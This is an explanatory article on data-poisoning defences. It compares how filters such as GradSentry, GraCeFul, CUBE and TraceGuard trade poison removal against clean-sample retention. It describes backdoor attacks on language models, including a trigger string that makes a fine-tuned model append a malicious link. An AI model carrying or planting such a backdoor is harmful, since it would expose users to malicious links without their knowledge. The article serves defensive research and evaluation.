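# Clean-sample retention in data-poisoning defences, and its trade-off with removing poisoned samples

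## What is a poisoned training set, and how does a filter clean it?

In a data-poisoning attack, an attacker changes some of a machine-learning model's training samples, or adds new ones, so that the trained model misbehaves in a way the attacker wants. This can happen even when the developer's code is sound and the training run looks normal. The poison rate is the fraction of the training set that is poisoned.

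The attack is possible because developers collect most of their data instead of writing it. Language models are trained on public web pages, and the big image datasets are largely lists of links to other people's sites. Carlini and colleagues demonstrated that an attacker could have gained control of 0.01% of one such dataset, LAION-400M, by buying expired domains it still linked to (cited in *SAGE*, Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026). There are few documented attacks on working systems. The taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) lists the poisoning of Microsoft's chatbot Tay by Twitter users in less than a day in 2016, mass emails meant to corrupt Gmail's spam filter, and near-copies of a ransomware family sent to the malware-scanning service VirusTotal.

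### An example: the malicious link

Suppose a company wants a language model that answers trivia questions. It fine-tunes an existing model (trains it a little further) on a few thousand question-and-answer pairs that an attacker has posted on a public site. Nine in ten pairs are fine. In the rest, the attacker has added a meaningless string such as "cf" to the question and an invitation to click on a malicious link to the end of the correct answer. The model learns to answer trivia, but it also learns to add the link whenever a question contains "cf". Someone who tests it only on ordinary questions will never see the link.

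Wu, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Gracefully Filtering Backdoor Samples for Generative Large Language Models without Retraining*, ran this attack on Llama-2-7B, an open language model from Meta, using trivia questions from FreebaseQA and a poison rate of 10%. The fine-tuned model produced exactly the response the attacker wanted on 99.30% of the questions containing the string, and still answered 63.45% of ordinary questions correctly.

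### Kinds of attack

The hidden rule in this example is a backdoor, and the string that sets it off is the trigger. NIST sorts data poisoning by aim into availability, targeted and backdoor attacks. An availability attack makes the model worse at everything, until it is useless. In early examples, attackers sent spam stuffed with words from legitimate mail, and the retrained spam filters began to block legitimate mail. A targeted attack changes the model's output on a few inputs the attacker picked in advance, such as one particular photograph. A backdoor works on any input that carries the trigger, so the attacker can keep making new inputs that set it off. *Securing AI Systems* (2025) instead classes backdoors as a special case of targeted poisoning.

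An availability attack is usually noticeable because it lowers the model's ordinary performance figures. A backdoor or targeted attack can leave those figures almost unchanged, so the developer has to look for the problem in the data or inside the model.

Attacks also differ in what they do to labels. A label is the output that a training sample teaches the model to give. *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (Kirci and Gursoy, 2025) gives the example of a tweet full of hate speech that carries a trigger and the label "no hate speech". Anyone who reads the tweet can see that the label is wrong. In a clean-label attack, the attacker puts the trigger only into harmless tweets, so every label stays correct. This is harder, because the text already fits its label without the trigger, and it typically takes more poisoned samples. But it suits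 cases where the attacker can submit data and someone else labels it. In malware classification, for example, anyone can upload a file, and antivirus engines supply the label.

Reading through the data is a weak defence against clean-label poison, in which the attacker alters a sample's features but not its label. Han and colleagues cite a study in which 48 professional annotators missed over 86% of such samples. The malicious-link attack counts as a wrong-label attack because the attacker rewrote the output, even though the trivia answer is still correct.

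### The four steps of a filter

A filter is a defence that deletes suspected poisoned samples from the training set before the final training run. It rests on the assumption that poisoned samples differ from ordinary ones in some measurable way. It works in four steps:

1. Compute a score for every sample, meant to be higher the more suspicious the sample is.
2. Choose a cut, a score above which a sample counts as poison.
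3. Delete every sample above the cut.
4. Train the model on what is left.

*Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks* (Alex, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2024) presents BaDLoss, a filter for image data that follows this pattern closely. It first trains a model for 30 passes through the data and records, after each pass, how badly the model does on each image. It then scores each image by how far its record is from those of 250 images that the defender knows to be clean. BaDLoss deletes a fixed share of the images, the 40% with the highest scores, and retrains on the rest. In the main test on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, about 8% of the images were poisoned, so at least 32 of every 100 images in the set were clean but deleted.

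That 40% was a separate choice from the score, which only ranks the samples and doesn't show where the poisoned ones end. Either the score or the cut can be wrong while the other is right. How filters choose the cut matters a great deal on clean data, and a later section covers this.

### Counting what the filter got right and wrong

Every sample is either poisoned or clean, and the filter either deletes it or keeps it, so there are four possible outcomes. The table shows them for an invented set of 1,000 samples, 100 of them poisoned, from which a filter deletes 140.

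| | Deleted | Kept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Poisoned** | 95 (poison deleted) | 5 (poison missed) | 100 |
| **Clean** | 45 (clean deleted) | 855 (clean kept) | 900 |
| **Total** | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

Four measures come out of these counts:

- Poison recall is the share of poisoned samples that the filter deletes: 95/100 = 95%.
- Precision is the share of deleted samples that really were poisoned: 95/140, or about 68%.
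- F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Here it is about 79%. It is high only when both are high.
- The clean false-positive rate is the share of clean samples that the filter deletes: 45/900 = 5%.

The other 95% of the clean samples stay in, and that share is the filter's clean-sample retention.

The 855 clean samples that the filter kept do not affect recall, precision or F1. If the set had 10,000 more clean samples and the filter kept them all, those three measures would not change, but the clean false-positive rate would fall from 5% to about 0.4%. Precision also depends heavily on the proportion of samples that are poisoned. If only 10 of the 1,000 samples were poisoned, a filter with the same 95% recall and 5% clean false-positive rate would have a precision of about 16%, meaning that about five in six of the samples it removed would be clean.

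Papers do not all use these names in the same way. *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) defines the false-positive rate as above, as a share of the clean samples. Han and colleagues use the term for the share of *deleted* samples that were clean, which is 100% minus precision. In one of their tests on CIFAR-10, with 500 poisoned images among 50,000, their filter deleted 995 images on average, about 490 of them poisoned. The false-positive rate is 50.8% by their definition and 1.0% as a share of the clean images.

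A filter can score samples well but put the cut in the wrong place. In *GradSentry*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) built a filter for language-model data and tested it on the malicious-link attack, again at a 10% poison rate. The score is based on the change that a sample would make to the model's weights in training, and a sample is more suspicious the more evenly that change spreads over many directions. They tried computing the score from various parts of the model. For one layer in the middle, the filter's automatic cut gave 100% recall and an F1 of 18.18%, which means that, with a tenth of the data poisoned, it deleted practically the entire training set. The score itself was good, because the best possible cut would have caught 94.8% of the poison with an F1 of 95.37%, but finding that cut required knowing which samples were poisoned.

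*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports the opposite failure. The testers mixed 100 poisoned samples into 5,040 ordinary mathematics exercises and ran several off-the-shelf anomaly detectors on them. Because they knew the poison rate, they could have the detectors flag the right share of samples, the most unusual 2%. Most of the combinations they tried still caught no poison, and the best reached an F1 of 0.378. Flagging the right share could not fix this, because the poisoned samples read like normal exercises and the detectors ranked them among the normal ones.

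### Measuring the model trained afterwards

Recall and precision describe the filter. Two further measures describe the trained model, which is what the developer ultimately cares about. Attack success rate is how often the model, when attacked, does what the attacker wanted. Clean test accuracy is how often the model is right on ordinary test inputs.

Alex and colleagues measure the success of a backdoor in an image classifier by adding the trigger to every test image outside the attacker's target class and counting how many the model then puts into that class. A targeted attack on a single photograph either works or fails, so Han and colleagues repeat the whole experiment 20 times and report the share of successes. For the question-answering models, Wu and colleagues require the response to match the expected text exactly, so both of their figures are lower bounds.

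In Zhao and colleagues' tests on FreebaseQA, the malicious-link attack succeeded 99.45% of the time without filtering, and clean test accuracy was 63.25%. After filtering with GradSentry's default settings, the attack success rate was zero and clean test accuracy was 62.35%.

Recall alone is a poor guide to whether a model is safe, because attack success often doesn't fall in step with it. Li and colleagues tested their filter against ToxicTextCLIP, an attack on models that match images with captions. The filter deleted 91.33% of the poison, but attack success rose slightly, from 93.1% to 94.0%. Deleting all of the poison in a separate control run brought attack success down to 1.55%, so the few samples that the filter missed were enough for the attack to work. On Tiny ImageNet, a larger image set, Han and colleagues' filter found only about half of the 250 poisoned images, yet attack success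 dropped from 30% to 10%. The size of that effect is uncertain because it reflects a fall from six successes to two in 20 trials.

### What the defender does not know

All of these numbers come from experiments in which the researchers planted the poison themselves. A developer who downloads a dataset knows less about it. According to Li and colleagues, the defender usually does not know whether there is any poison, which samples contain it, what the poison rate is, how the attack works or what it is for.

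Defenders often don't know what kind of attack they face, which is a problem because most filters look for one particular anomaly. Several attackers may also poison the same training set independently. When Alex and colleagues planted seven backdoors in CIFAR-10 at once, the best of the six earlier defences they tried left three working almost perfectly.

Poison rates vary widely. Experiments on filters often use 1% or 10%, but Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported in October 2025 that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor in language models of up to 13 billion parameters. Those documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. The backdoor only made the model produce gibberish, and the researchers do not know whether more harmful behaviour would need more documents. Even so, a defender who assumes a poison rate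 of 10% could overestimate it by several orders of magnitude.

Standard filtering software has the same gap. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a widely used open-source library, has a poison-detection module (*art.defences.detector.poison*) with one function that marks each sample as clean or poisoned and another that produces the table of four outcomes. The second function requires a list of which samples are truly clean, which anybody who needs a filter does not have. One of the module's filters, based on a method called spectral signatures, also has a setting for the expected share of poison, which is 33% by default.

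A developer who runs the hypothetical filter above sees only the bottom row of the table, which shows 140 samples deleted and 860 kept. The developer would see the same number of deletions whether 95 of the 140 were poisoned or nobody had attacked the dataset and all 140 were clean.

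## How is clean-sample retention defined, and what does it leave out?

If nobody had attacked that dataset, the filter would have kept 860 of 1,000 clean samples, so its clean-sample retention would be 86%.

Zhao and colleagues give this definition in an appendix to their paper of May 2026, where they call the measure "clean sample identification accuracy". They wanted it because untrusted data may contain no poison at all, in which case a filter should leave it alone. They took the four question-answering datasets from their main experiments, added no poison, ran the filter and counted the samples that remained:

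CleanAcc = (samples retained ÷ all samples) × 100%

The formula doesn't distinguish poisoned samples from clean ones, so it only works on a clean-only set, meaning a filter test set with no poisoned samples. In the attacked version of the example, where 95 of the 140 deleted samples were poisoned, the formula would still give 86%, but the filter kept 855 of its 900 clean samples, or 95%. Retention on a poisoned set therefore has to be calculated as the number of clean samples kept divided by the total number of clean samples, which gives the same result as the formula on a clean-only set.

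### The same figure as specificity

Clean-sample retention is what doctors and statisticians call specificity, which for a medical test is the share of healthy people it correctly clears. *Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models* (2025) uses the matching terms for a filter's four outcomes: clean samples deleted are false positives (FP), clean samples kept are true negatives (TN), poisoned samples deleted are true positives (TP), and poisoned samples missed are false negatives (FN).

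Specificity is TN/(TN + FP). On a clean-only set every sample is either a true negative or a false positive, so TN + FP is the whole set and

CleanAcc = TN/(TN + FP) = 1 − FP/(TN + FP).

The last fraction is the clean false-positive rate, so retention is 100% minus that rate.

Zhao and colleagues' name for clean-sample retention includes the word "accuracy", which is correct when the dataset contains no poison. A filter's accuracy is the share of all samples it classifies correctly, (TP + TN) divided by the total. With no poison, TP is zero and every sample is clean, so accuracy equals retention. On a poisoned set, the two differ. In most papers, "clean accuracy" means the trained model's accuracy on clean test data.

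### Why recall and F1 fail without poison

Poison recall is TP/(TP + FN). This is 0/0 when there are no poisoned samples, so Zhao and colleagues treat recall as undefined on their clean-only sets.

F1 is more misleading, because it still produces a number. On a clean-only set, its formula, 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN), reduces to 0/FP, which is zero whether the filter deletes one sample or a thousand. If the filter deletes nothing, which is the perfect result, F1 is 0/0. Precision behaves the same way.

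Other common measures also require poisoned samples. Pal, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor Secrets Unveiled*, compare filters mainly by AUROC. To calculate it, they try every possible cutoff, plot poison recall against the clean false-positive rate, and take the area under the curve. The result is the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned sample gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen clean one, so it can't be calculated without poisoned samples. They also use a normalized corruption ratio, which is the share of poison among the samples kept, divided by the poison rate. For the invented filter this is (5/860)/10%, or about 5.8%, but on a clean-only set it is 0/0 and therefore undefined.

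When a dataset does contain poison, a filter with a high AUROC can also flag many clean samples. In one of Pal and colleagues' tests, 10% of the CIFAR-10 images carried a small patch as a backdoor trigger. Their filter had an AUROC of 0.95. At its built-in threshold, it flagged every poisoned image and 15.6% of the clean ones, about 7,000 out of 45,000.

### Working out clean deletions from recall and F1

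Many papers give recall and F1 for poisoned sets but no count of clean deletions. A reader can usually recover the count. Write R for recall and P for precision. Rearranging the formula for F1 gives

P = F1 × R/(2R − F1).

If the set contains N poisoned samples, a filter with recall R and precision P catches R × N of them and deletes R × N/P samples in total. The difference is the number of clean samples deleted.

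Zhao and colleagues tested WebQA, a set of 3,401 questions, using rare words as the trigger and a poison rate of 10%, which gives 340 poisoned samples and 3,061 clean ones. They report a recall of 100% and an F1 of 71.50%.

1. Precision is 0.7150 × 1/(2 − 0.7150) = 0.5564.
2. Total deletions are 340/0.5564, or about 611.
3. Of those, 611 − 340 = 271 were clean.
4. 271 out of 3,061 is a clean false-positive rate of 8.9%, so retention was 91.1%.

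The same arithmetic works for the two rival filters tested on this set. CUBE, which clusters the model's internal representations of the samples, also had 100% recall, but its F1 of 52.31% means it must have deleted about 620 clean samples. GraCeFul, the gradient-clustering filter from Wu and colleagues' paper, had a recall of 88.53% and an F1 of 93.92%, which give a precision of 100%. It missed 39 poisoned samples and deleted no clean ones.

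That last result is a good reason not to use the conversion in place of a clean-only test. GraCeFul deleted no clean samples from the poisoned WebQA, but kept only 52.46% of the same dataset when it contained no poison. This kind of filter recalculates its groups or cut for each dataset, so its behaviour under attack may not carry over to clean data.

The conversion also fails when a filter catches no poisoned samples, because recall and F1 are then both zero no matter how many clean samples it deletes. This happened when Zhao and colleagues computed their score from one of the model's early layers.

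### Two meanings of "conservative"

Zhao and colleagues call GradSentry a "conservative and reliable filtering strategy" in the main text of their paper because it prioritises removing all poisoned samples. In the appendix, they call it "conservative when no attack is present" because it keeps most of the clean data.

In the main text, a "conservative" filter deletes doubtful samples to avoid backdoors, while in the appendix it keeps them to avoid losing data. Lowering the cutoff therefore makes a filter more conservative in the first sense and less conservative in the second. A filter that deleted the entire training set would be as conservative as possible by the main text's standard, since no poison would survive.

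The appendix's usage fits better with statistics and with other work on backdoors. *MM-BD* (2022) tests whether a whole model contains a backdoor. At its significance level of 0.05, the test should in theory raise false alarms on 5% of clean models. For fewer false alarms, the paper recommends a "more conservative significance level", which moderately reduces detection. *LoRA as Oracle* (2026) also examines models instead of data. It describes its detection step as conservative because that step abstained on 36 of 48 clean models and raised false alarms on the other 12.

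From here on, a conservative filter is one that deletes little or nothing when there is no attack.

### Other names, and one measure that is different

Chan and Ong (2019), in *Poison as a Cure*, use the medical terms specificity for clean samples and sensitivity (recall) for poisoned ones. Their specificity is clean-sample retention measured under attack.

Some papers make the same calculation for inputs to a trained model. *Beating Backdoor Attack at Its Own Game* (Liu, Sangiovanni-Vincentelli and Yue, 2023) describes a defence that adds its own pattern to each test image and rejects the image if the model's prediction changes, and reports the "ratio of rejected clean data", or C-REJ. *IBD-PSC* (Hou, Feng and colleagues, 2024) also screens test inputs, and reports a false-positive rate on models with no backdoor. Neither figure measures how many clean samples a training-set filter retains.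 Deleting a clean training sample changes what the model learns, while rejecting a clean test input only leaves one user without an answer.

Han and colleagues define the false-positive rate as 100% minus precision, which statisticians call the false discovery rate. Ranking filters by this rate can give the opposite order from ranking them by retention. The table uses Han and colleagues' average counts for one attack on CIFAR-10, with 500 poisoned images among 50,000. SAGE is their own filter. Deep k-NN flags images whose label disagrees with those of their nearest neighbours, and EPIC drops images that are isolated from the rest during training.

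| Filter | Images deleted | Clean images deleted | Clean share of deletions | Clean-sample retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE | 844 | 362 | 42.9% | 99.3% |
| Deep k-NN | 205 | 186 | 90.7% | 99.6% |
| EPIC | 19,405 | 19,347 | 99.7% | 60.9% |

By Han and colleagues' measure, Deep k-NN looks about twice as bad as SAGE, although it deleted half as many clean images. It also looks fairly close to EPIC, which deleted about a hundred times as many clean images as Deep k-NN. Deep k-NN's real weakness in this test was recall, since it caught only 19 of the 500 poisoned images. The measure would be useless on a clean-only set, where it is 100% for any filter that deletes even one sample.

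Han and colleagues also report the fraction of the training set that each filter removed. If the set contained only clean samples, that fraction would equal 100% minus retention.

### What papers and toolkits report

*SoK* (2025) reviews 181 papers on backdoor defences from nine leading security and AI conferences, and records whether each paper evaluated performance with no attack. Very different tests can meet this criterion, and many of them don't involve counting samples.

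Among papers on training-set filters, Zhao and colleagues report retention directly, for four datasets. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026) reports the false-positive rate on clean samples when no training data is poisoned, for each of five training runs.

Two older papers also ran their filters on entirely clean datasets, but reported the accuracy of the model trained afterwards. *UltraClean* (2023) found accuracy unaffected and concluded that the filter was safe to use "under any circumstance". *Training set cleansing of backdoor poisoning by self-supervised representation learning* (2022) acknowledges that its filter will always reject some training samples, even from a clean dataset, but the accompanying table shows only model accuracy. *Trap and Replace* (2022), whose method is not a filter, also compares defences on clean CIFAR-10 by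 accuracy.

Model accuracy is a poor proxy for the number of samples a filter deletes. A large dataset may contain many near-duplicates, and a filter could delete thousands of them before accuracy changed. The same filter might noticeably lower the accuracy of a model trained on a smaller or more varied dataset.

Five more of the filter papers present their main results on poisoned sets:

- Pal and colleagues report AUROC, recall and the clean false-positive rate.
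- *Activation Gradient based Poisoned Sample Detection Against Backdoor Attacks* (2023) reports recall and the false-positive rate, and finds that the latter falls close to zero when the defender has many verified clean samples to compare against.
- Chan and Ong report specificity and sensitivity.
- Han and colleagues report attack success, model accuracy and the removal figures above.
- *Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models* uses a poison rate of 20%, chosen so that there would be enough poisoned samples to measure.

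At least four of these nine papers include a clean-only test, and at least two count the clean samples. The nine are not a random sample, so these fractions don't estimate how common either practice is in the field. They do show that headline results often omit how many samples a filter would delete from clean data.

The test would be nearly meaningless for SAGE, which compares each image with a small set of verified examples that by default includes two confirmed poisons. A clean-only dataset has no poisons to confirm, and without any in the verified set, SAGE's formula gives every image a score of zero. SAGE would therefore delete nothing and automatically get 100% retention.

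The documentation for the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox describes neither a retention figure nor a clean-only test. A developer with a dataset from a trusted source can still run a clean-only test with the toolbox's existing functions, by labelling every sample as clean in the input to the evaluation function. Every deletion in the resulting table is then a false positive.

### What the figure leaves out

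A filter that removes nothing has a retention of 100%. Judged by retention alone, it is at least as good as any of the filters above, so retention needs to be reported alongside recall.

Random deletion gives a useful baseline for the pair. A filter that deletes 30% of the samples at random will on average keep 70% of the clean ones and catch 30% of the poisoned ones, and the two always add up to 100%. A filter is only better than chance if retention and recall, measured on the same set, add up to more. (The excess is known in medicine as Youden's index.)

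Some well-known filters have failed this test. Chan and Ong tried activation clustering, which splits the model's internal activations for a class into two groups and flags the smaller one. Against one of their nine attacks with a large, faint trigger, it kept 50.6% of the clean samples and caught 13.0% of the poisoned ones. Those rates add up to 63.6%, while deleting the same number of samples at random would give about 100% on average. Chan and Ong's own filter kept 99.7% and caught 89.8% against the same attack.

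Retention is also the wrong measure for a method designed to keep only some of the clean samples. Meta-Sift, one of the methods in Han and colleagues' comparison, selects a small subset of samples as clean, 1,000 by default. On a clean set of 50,000 images, its retention would be 2% even if it worked as intended. To use it as a filter, Han and colleagues had to delete the 1,000 images at the other end of its ranking.

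The retention figure also leaves out which samples the filter deleted. Pal and colleagues studied a score that measures how often a model's prediction stays the same when an image's pixel values are multiplied by factors from 2 to 12. Backdoored images tend to keep their prediction because the trigger survives, but some clean images do too, mostly those in which the main object is dark enough to stay recognisable when brightened. A filter using this score would therefore tend to delete clean pictures of dark objects. A developer whose application depends on such pictures might lose many of the samples they need, even at 95% retention.

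Retention can also stay high when a filter removes many clean images from one class. The CIFAR-10 training set has ten classes of 5,000 images each. A filter could delete 35% of one class and nothing from the other nine, and its retention would still be 96.5%.

Finally, the measure counts every deletion from a clean-only set as a mistake. "Clean" only means that no attacker touched the sample. It may still be mislabelled, garbled or a duplicate, and removing it may not harm the model. Retention therefore doesn't measure how much these deletions harm the model.

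### How precise is it?

Sampling error is usually small. For a share p measured on n samples, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). Zhao and colleagues' filter kept 89.36% of WebQA's 3,401 samples, which gives a standard error of 0.53 percentage points and a 95% margin of error of about one point.

The same filter kept more than 99% of the clean samples in each of the other three datasets, and the gap between these and WebQA is around ten times the margin of error. The average across all four is 97.17%, but a developer with a fifth dataset has little basis for expecting that figure, because retention could be as low as it was on WebQA.

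Hou and colleagues' test-time detector shows a similar pattern. They trained five clean models on each of three image datasets, changing only the random seed. The detector's false-positive rate was 2.1% to 3.0% on CIFAR-10, 6.1% to 7.0% on a set of traffic signs, and 0.3% to 0.4% on a 200-class subset of ImageNet. Retraining on the same dataset changed the rate by less than one percentage point, but the rate on traffic signs was about twenty times the rate on the ImageNet subset. They suspect the rate was higher on traffic signs because the images are so simple that the models overfit to them.

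The random seed sometimes has a larger effect. The standard-error formula assumes that the filter removes each sample independently, but filters based on clustering remove samples in groups. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* tested such a filter on clean CIFAR-10 with five seeds. Three runs flagged nothing, while the other two flagged 1,731 (3.46%) and 1,499 (3.00%) of the 50,000 images. The cause of this difference is unknown. On a set of chest X-rays, none of the five runs flagged anything.

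Retention averaged 98.7% over the five CIFAR-10 runs. With 50,000 images, the formula gives a margin of error of only 0.1 points, but no run came within a point of the average. A developer who ran the filter once would have lost either no images or at least 1,499.

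## How much clean data do filters remove when nothing is poisoned?

Filters delete anywhere from none to about half of the samples in a dataset that contains no poison. At least five papers since February 2025 have measured this, testing nine filters between them on question-answering data, captioned images and small photographs.

### Question-answering data

Zhao and colleagues ran the broadest of these tests on language-model data. They compared their filter, GradSentry, with two older ones, CUBE and GraCeFul, on four question-and-answer datasets drawn from web searches (WebQA), trivia (FreebaseQA), conversations (CoQA) and search-engine queries (NQ). The table shows clean-sample retention.

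| Dataset | Samples | CUBE | GraCeFul | GradSentry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebQA | 3,401 | 79.45% | 52.46% | 89.36% |
| FreebaseQA | 5,000 | 66.16% | 95.70% | 99.94% |
| CoQA | 5,000 | 56.76% | 77.64% | 99.94% |
| NQ | 5,000 | 91.16% | 91.66% | 99.42% |
| Average | | 73.38% | 79.37% | 97.17% |

GraCeFul had the worst result, deleting about 1,617 of WebQA's 3,401 clean samples. CUBE's worst result was on CoQA, where it deleted 2,162 of 5,000. GradSentry deleted three samples each from FreebaseQA and CoQA, 29 from NQ and about 362 from WebQA, so WebQA, the smallest of the four datasets, accounted for more than 90% of its deletions.

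The three filters differ in which datasets they handle well, so a developer can't use one filter's retention on a dataset to predict another's. WebQA had the worst retention under GraCeFul and GradSentry but the second best under CUBE. GraCeFul did best on FreebaseQA, deleting 215 samples, while CUBE deleted 1,692 from the same dataset.

### The same filters under attack

If a filter deleted the same share of clean samples with or without an attack, nobody would need a separate clean-only test.

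Zhao and colleagues' main experiment can be used to check this. They attacked the same four datasets at a 10% poison rate, using four kinds of trigger: a rare word, a fixed sentence about having watched a 3D movie, different words placed in separate parts of the input, and a rewrite of the input in the style of the Bible. The recall and F1 for each of the 16 poisoned sets are enough to work out how many clean samples were deleted. The next table gives the share of clean samples deleted, with the range over the four triggers in the "attacked" columns.

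| Dataset | CUBE, attacked | CUBE, no attack | GraCeFul, attacked | GraCeFul, no attack | GradSentry, attacked | GradSentry, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebQA | 20.0–22.7% | 20.6% | 0% | 47.5% | 8.0–9.6% | 10.6% |
| FreebaseQA | 33.8–37.7% | 33.8% | 0% | 4.3% | under 0.1% | 0.1% |
| CoQA | 21.7–48.1% | 43.2% | 0% | 22.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| NQ | 9.1–41.7% | 8.8% | 0% | 8.3% | 0.5–0.6% | 0.6% |

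GraCeFul deleted no clean samples from the 16 poisoned sets, but it deleted about 3,367 samples, or 18% of the total, from the four unpoisoned sets. Someone choosing among the three filters by clean false-positive rate under attack would have picked GraCeFul as the safest, even though it deleted the most data of the three from the unpoisoned WebQA set.

GradSentry removes about the same share of clean data whether or not the dataset is poisoned. Without poisoning, the share rises slightly on WebQA and stays below 1% on the other three datasets, as it does with poisoning.

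CUBE's clean-sample losses are less consistent. On WebQA and FreebaseQA, they are about the same with and without an attack. On NQ, CUBE deleted about 9% of the clean samples when there was no attack or when the trigger was a rare word or a fixed sentence, but 34.6% when the attacker planted several words and 41.7% when the attacker used the Bible style. Testing CUBE on NQ without poison therefore gives a figure close to its lowest loss.

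A filter's false-positive rate on clean samples, measured under attack, may not predict its rate when nothing is poisoned; it can be too high or too low. The number of samples a filter deletes is also an unreliable sign of an attack. On WebQA, GraCeFul deleted 301 to 305 samples when 340 were poisoned, and five times as many when none were.

These experiments don't show how much clean data the filters remove at poison rates between 0% and 10%. Zhao and colleagues tested lower rates and found that at 5% or less, GradSentry's F1 averaged 82.38%, well ahead of the other two filters. But they give these results as averages over all datasets and triggers, and F1 falls as poison gets rarer even if the filter deletes the same share of clean samples. GraCeFul's clean losses probably start somewhere in this range. If so, its clean-only figure would be the better guide to a set with a handful of poisoned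 samples, since such a set is nearly identical to a clean one.

### Images with captions

Li and colleagues tested their filter, TraceGuard, on unpoisoned image-caption pairs. It ranks the pairs in several ways, for example by how much a caption differs from those of similar images, and deletes pairs near the top of several rankings.

In separate tests, TraceGuard deleted 5.00% of CC3M, whose captions come from the web, and 10.00% of the training images and 5.01% of the validation images in COCO, a set of everyday photographs that people captioned by hand. The figures are so round because the filter normally chooses how much to delete from a fixed list of fractions.

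Then they mixed the three with a fourth source, CIRR, in which the text describes how one picture should differ from another. Each source contributed the same number of pairs. TraceGuard deleted 20.00% of the mixture, spread very unevenly:

| Source | Deleted when alone | Deleted in the mixture |
|---|---|---|
| CC3M | 5.00% | 41.42% |
| CIRR | not tested | 25.77% |
| COCO training | 10.00% | 7.07% |
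| COCO validation | 5.01% | 5.73% |

In a mixture of 4,000 pairs, with 1,000 from each source, the filter would delete 414 pairs from CC3M and 57 from COCO validation. It deleted CC3M pairs at more than eight times its earlier rate, although only the other data in the mixture had changed.

This result is more worrying than the average suggests, because training sets are usually mixtures. It also means that a developer can't estimate the total loss by testing a filter on each source separately and adding up the losses. Based on the three sources with separate figures, the expected loss for that part of the mixture was under 7%, but the actual loss was about 18%.

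TraceGuard's results under attack only partly match these figures. Over 19 attacks, it deleted an average of 5.4% of the clean pairs, with a range from 0% to 16.2%. In the four attacks that used CC3M, it deleted 3.6% to 4.7% of them, close to the 5.00% it deleted from unpoisoned CC3M. For this one source, the losses under attack were a decent guide to the loss without poisoning. But the results from the 19 attacks gave no reason to expect a 20% loss.

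Requiring several signs of poisoning before deleting a pair may not prevent false alarms. Li and colleagues counted on how many of TraceGuard's six measurements each clean pair fell among the most extreme 10%. In CC3M, clean pairs that were extreme on several measurements were much more likely to be deleted, and the filter removed 43.46% of those that were extreme on three or more. In COCO validation, TraceGuard was most likely to delete pairs that weren't extreme on any measurement, removing 5.45% of them compared with 2.82% of the pairs that were extreme on three or more. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their selection rules "do not reliably abstain" when there is no poison.

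The choice of encoder, the pretrained model that turns images and captions into numbers, could also change these figures a lot. Against the Shadowcast attack, TraceGuard caught all of the poison with either SigLIP or OpenCLIP as the encoder, but it deleted 7.39% of the clean pairs with SigLIP and 49.90% with OpenCLIP.

### Images for classifiers

Gao, Peng and colleagues argue in *Try to Poison My Deep Learning Data?* (February 2025) that a filter has to be usable on clean data because most datasets in practice are clean. They ran three filters on unpoisoned CIFAR-10. Their own filter, Telltale, looks for unusual patterns in how a model's error on each image fluctuates late in training. ASSET trains a model in a way meant to drive up its error on poisoned images. Confusion Training adds deliberately mislabelled clean images so that the model struggles to learn anything except the backdoor.

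They also tested the three filters against Narcissus, a clean-label attack in which they poisoned only 0.05% of the images, and against a partial backdoor, whose trigger works only on images from one class. The table gives the share of clean images the filters deleted.

| Filter | No attack | Narcissus | Partial backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASSET | 37.02% | 1.46% | 37.52% |
| Confusion Training | 6.59% | 8.31% | 2.35% |
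| Telltale | 1.24% | 0.61% | 0.45% |

ASSET removed about 18,500 of the 50,000 unpoisoned images. Extrapolating from the Narcissus result alone would have given an estimate of about 730.

A poison rate of 0.05% is 25 images, which seems too few to cut ASSET's clean losses from 37% to 1.5% on their own. Gao and colleagues trained for 400 passes through the data in the Narcissus test and 120 in the partial-backdoor test, so the training settings may explain part of the difference. The 37% loss seems less likely to be a fluke, since the partial-backdoor test produced nearly the same figure.

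Gao and colleagues call Confusion Training's 6.59% removal rate "low and negligible". That is about 3,300 CIFAR-10 images, or two-thirds as many as in one of the dataset's ten classes. Whether a developer can spare that many depends on the application, so the loss isn't obviously negligible.

Telltale deleted about 620 clean images when nothing was poisoned, which is a good result but worse than the paper's abstract implies. The abstract gives a false-positive rate of at most 0.61% in all evaluations. That is true of the CIFAR-10 tests under attack, but the rate in the clean-only test was twice that. Against four standard triggers on CIFAR-10, Telltale deleted only 0.14% to 0.23% of the clean images, so the share it lost without an attack was at least five times as large.

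A small change to a filter can greatly increase how much clean data it removes. Telltale's last step sorts the images into groups with a method that may put them all in a single group. Gao and colleagues replaced that method with two common ones in turn, k-means and hierarchical clustering, each of which had to form exactly two groups. They left the rest of the filter unchanged. On a clean dataset, the k-means version deleted 50.97% of the images and the hierarchical version deleted 42.84%. Both versions caught at least 97% of the poison on poisoned data, so a test of recall alone would not have revealed the loss of clean data.

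The filter in *SCR* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is the newest, and the only one that deleted no images from several unpoisoned datasets. The datasets were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, which together contain 200,000 training images. When the datasets were poisoned, the filter deleted on average 1.96% of the clean images in CIFAR-10, 0.43% in CIFAR-100 and 0.23% in Tiny ImageNet. These figures therefore overstate how much clean data it removes when nothing is poisoned.

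SCR's retention of clean data depends almost entirely on a check it makes before judging individual images. If no class stands out from the rest, it leaves the whole dataset alone. When Yang and colleagues removed this check and ran the filter on the poisoned sets again, its recall barely changed, but it deleted 47% of the clean images in CIFAR-10, 56% in CIFAR-100 and 63% in Tiny ImageNet. Each attack had a single target class, so nearly all the classes contained no mislabelled or altered target images. The percentages are therefore a fair indication of how much SCR would remove from an unpoisoned dataset without the check.

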